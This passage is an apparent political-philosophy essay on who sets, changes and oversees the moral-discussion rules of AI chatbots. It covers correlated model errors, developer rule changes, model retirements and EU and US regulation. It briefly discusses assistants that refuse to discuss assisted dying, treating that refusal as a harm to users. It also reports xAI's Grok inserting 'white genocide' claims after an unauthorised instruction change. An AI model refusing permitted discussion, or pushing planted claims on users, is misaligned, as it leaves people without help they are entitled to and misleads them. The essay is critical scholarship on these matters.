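In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman consider programs that make decisions about people for no good reason. An employer's program might reject applicants because of a quirk in its data that has nothing to do with the job. Creel and Hellman argue that this is not usually a special moral wrong, even if it is foolish, because the applicant can try elsewhere. But if every employer uses the same program, or different programs built from the same data, the quirk shuts the applicant out of much of working life.

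Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of ten employers arbitrarily rejects 30 percent of qualified applicants. If their programs are independent, an applicant can expect three rejections, and the chance that all ten reject her is about 6 in a million. If all ten use one program, she can still expect three rejections, but the chance of ten is 30 percent. The employers make just as many arbitrary rejections in both cases, but when they share a program, the same people bear all of them. Creel and Hellman accordingly don't insist on removing the arbitrariness. One remedy they suggest is to add randomness, so that the same people aren't rejected everywhere.

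For Creel and Hellman, an arbitrary decision becomes worse as it spreads. This is almost the reverse of the increasing returns in Gaus's game, where an arbitrary rule that everyone shares is better than a patchwork. Both views can be right because they concern different kinds of cases. People share a rule about photographs so that they can hold one another to it, but a job applicant gains nothing from all employers rejecting her for the same reason.

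Creel and Hellman's argument has less force when applied to how chatbots answer moral questions, which they weren't writing about. If every assistant follows D, Ben can't get a machine's opinion on assisted dying, but he can ask a friend, a priest or a doctor. The argument has more force if every assistant follows H and refuses to discuss the subject, particularly for someone with nobody else to ask. It has the most force where an assistant's rules affect decisions about people. A rule about how to summarize a gap in someone's employment might be acceptable to everyone when one company uses it, but if ten thousand companies use it, an applicant with a gap might have good reason to prefer no rule at all. Scale can therefore affect whether a rule is eligible, because people judge a rule partly by how often they will encounter it.

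The similarity between different developers' models can partly be measured. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

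Liwei Jiang and colleagues found something similar in open-ended writing in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river or, less often, to a weaver.

Neither result concerns behavior rules as such. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), by Jifan Zhang and colleagues, tested 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on a very large number of requests that set two legitimate values against each other, such as fairness and a business's profits. The models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. This shows that developers haven't all settled on the same priorities, but not how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement.

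On contested moral questions, though, the published rules of two large developers are similar. OpenAI's default of objectivity is close to D, and so is Anthropic's guidance that Claude should give balanced information on hot-button issues and, by default, not share its own opinions. If other developers follow, the result will be a kind of convergence, but only among a handful of companies that watch one another and face similar commercial risks, and Ana, Ben and Chi will not have taken part in it.

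### Who can change a rule, and who can change it back

Pettit calls a choice arbitrary if the person who makes it has unchecked power over those it affects. Something close to this happened at xAI in May 2025, when its chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorization, in breach of company policy. It promised to publish the instructions and to stop employees from changing them without review.

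A review of this kind protects users from a rogue employee, but not from the company. OpenAI goes somewhat further, arguing that published rules restrain a developer because the developer can't change them quietly. It has also publicly promised never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity. Such a promise makes a breach embarrassing and gives journalists something to check, but users couldn't stop OpenAI from withdrawing it.

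The stray settings file in the earlier examples also has a real counterpart, although it involved a smaller matter than a moral rule. In January 2026, while adjusting one model's thinking time, OpenAI lowered a setting it had meant to leave alone. It restored the setting on February 4, more than three weeks later. In June 2025, it withdrew a new version of another model less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. OpenAI disclosed both incidents in its release notes.

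These cases support one point in the developers' favor, which is that they can undo a bad release in days. A custom that has taken hold among millions of people is very hard to reverse, because nobody gains by being the only one to abandon it. So path dependence needn't leave people stuck with D, as it left Gaus's nine players stuck with M2.

But users can't reverse these choices themselves. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models. In October it removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, but businesses using the model through OpenAI's programming interface could keep it, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). How long people can keep a familiar assistant therefore depends partly on what kind of customer they are.

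Users' protests delayed the retirement of GPT-4o but did not prevent it. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT's menu in August 2025, many people objected, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. In February 2026 OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. A minority that small could include several hundred thousand people. In Gaus's game, they could have kept following their old rule among themselves, and the other players would have had no authority to stop them.

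A release therefore lacks what Gaus in 2012 called "an ongoing social choice". His inference from steps 1 and 3 to step 5 doesn't strictly need one. If D is eligible and Ben has more reason to follow a shared D than a solitary A, it is enough that D is in force, whoever put it there. But convergence also provided two things that Gaus never had to list as premises. When people keep following a rule they are free to drop, their conduct is evidence that they can accept it, and no one person controls the result. A developer that puts D in force by a release needs other evidence that people can accept it, and the developer keeps control of the result.

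### What a defender of the developers can say

A defender can first argue that any eligible rule would bind just as many people. If the developer had chosen A, Ana would have the complaint that Ben has now. If it had written no rule, the model's behavior would still have affected the same 900 million users. So the number of people affected can't be an objection to D in particular.

This is correct, and it refutes a common version of the complaint. It doesn't answer the objection to one company having so much power, because that objection isn't about D. It also assumes that the developer had to choose one rule for everybody, when it could have offered personal settings.

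The defender next replies that users can reaffirm or reject a rule by staying or switching, much as Gaus's players do. A person who wants to keep a model indefinitely can even download an open-weight model and run it on their own equipment. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025, and it can't replace copies already on people's computers.

Switching restores part of what a release takes away, but Ben has to choose a whole product, so he may stay with an assistant whose moral rules he dislikes because it is good at accounts. An assistant that remembers years of his conversations is also harder to leave. Switching would not help Ben if every major assistant followed something like D, and it does nothing for his landlord in any case.

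The defender's last reply is that no alternative is better, because nobody agrees on how billions of people should vote. Suppose an assistant has 500 million users in one country and 100 million in each of two others. In the large country, 40 percent of users prefer D to A, and in each of the smaller ones, 60 percent do. D loses with about 46 percent of the vote if each user has one vote, but wins two to one if each country does. People would also have to decide whether to count the votes of children and of those who are affected by the assistant but don't use it.

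This is Steingrüber and Baum's worry about procedures on a larger scale. It is a good reason not to demand a global vote on chatbot rules, but it doesn't justify giving the developer the final say. People who can't agree on how to choose a rule may still agree that someone other than the developer should be able to overturn it. This condition is less demanding than agreement on how to choose, and Ganghof relies on something similar when he proposes that a fair political process should be able to correct the results of social evolution.

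### Whether a public body could change the rule

The European Union has the strongest powers of this kind among Western governments. Under its AI Act, the European Commission has been able to enforce duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to a model's reach, so European law already treats scale as a reason for supervision.

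The Commission could use these powers to remove a dangerous rule, but they are badly suited to choosing between two acceptable ones. Neither D nor A poses a systemic risk. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, which might cover an extreme version of V in which an assistant pressed its verdicts on vulnerable users. In Gaus's terms, the Commission can sometimes act on a defeater, but it has no general power to select from the eligible set.

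In September 2026, six American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might find that an assistant didn't follow its published rules, but the accord gives no public body the power to replace D with A.

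The US government has more influence as a customer. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". A developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to adopt something like D for those models, and perhaps for all its models if separate versions cost too much. Users would then live with a rule that a government had encouraged, though nobody had consulted them and no legislature had voted for it.

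A legislature could also write the rule itself. In 2023, several Chinese government agencies jointly issued measures that require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". This meets the demand that a public authority set the rule, but it doesn't ensure that everyone subject to the rule has sufficient reason to accept it. An American law on how chatbots may discuss assisted dying would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

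Speed is a further obstacle. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) observes that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes quickly. By the time a parliament had debated the rule on side effects in one version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI could have revised it several times. A public body would do better to regulate how developers make changes, for example by requiring notice and a right of appeal, than to approve each rule. Abiri recommends something similar, with public records of changes, stated reasons and an impartial review that can correct the rule as well as the individual decision.

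Such a body would still answer to only some of the people whom the rule affects. If the European Parliament voted for A after a fair debate, a developer might offer A in Europe and keep D elsewhere, or it might adopt A worldwide because one version is cheaper to maintain. If it adopted A worldwide, a user in Brazil would live under a rule that Europeans had chosen democratically, but she would have had no more say in it than if an executive in San Francisco had picked it.
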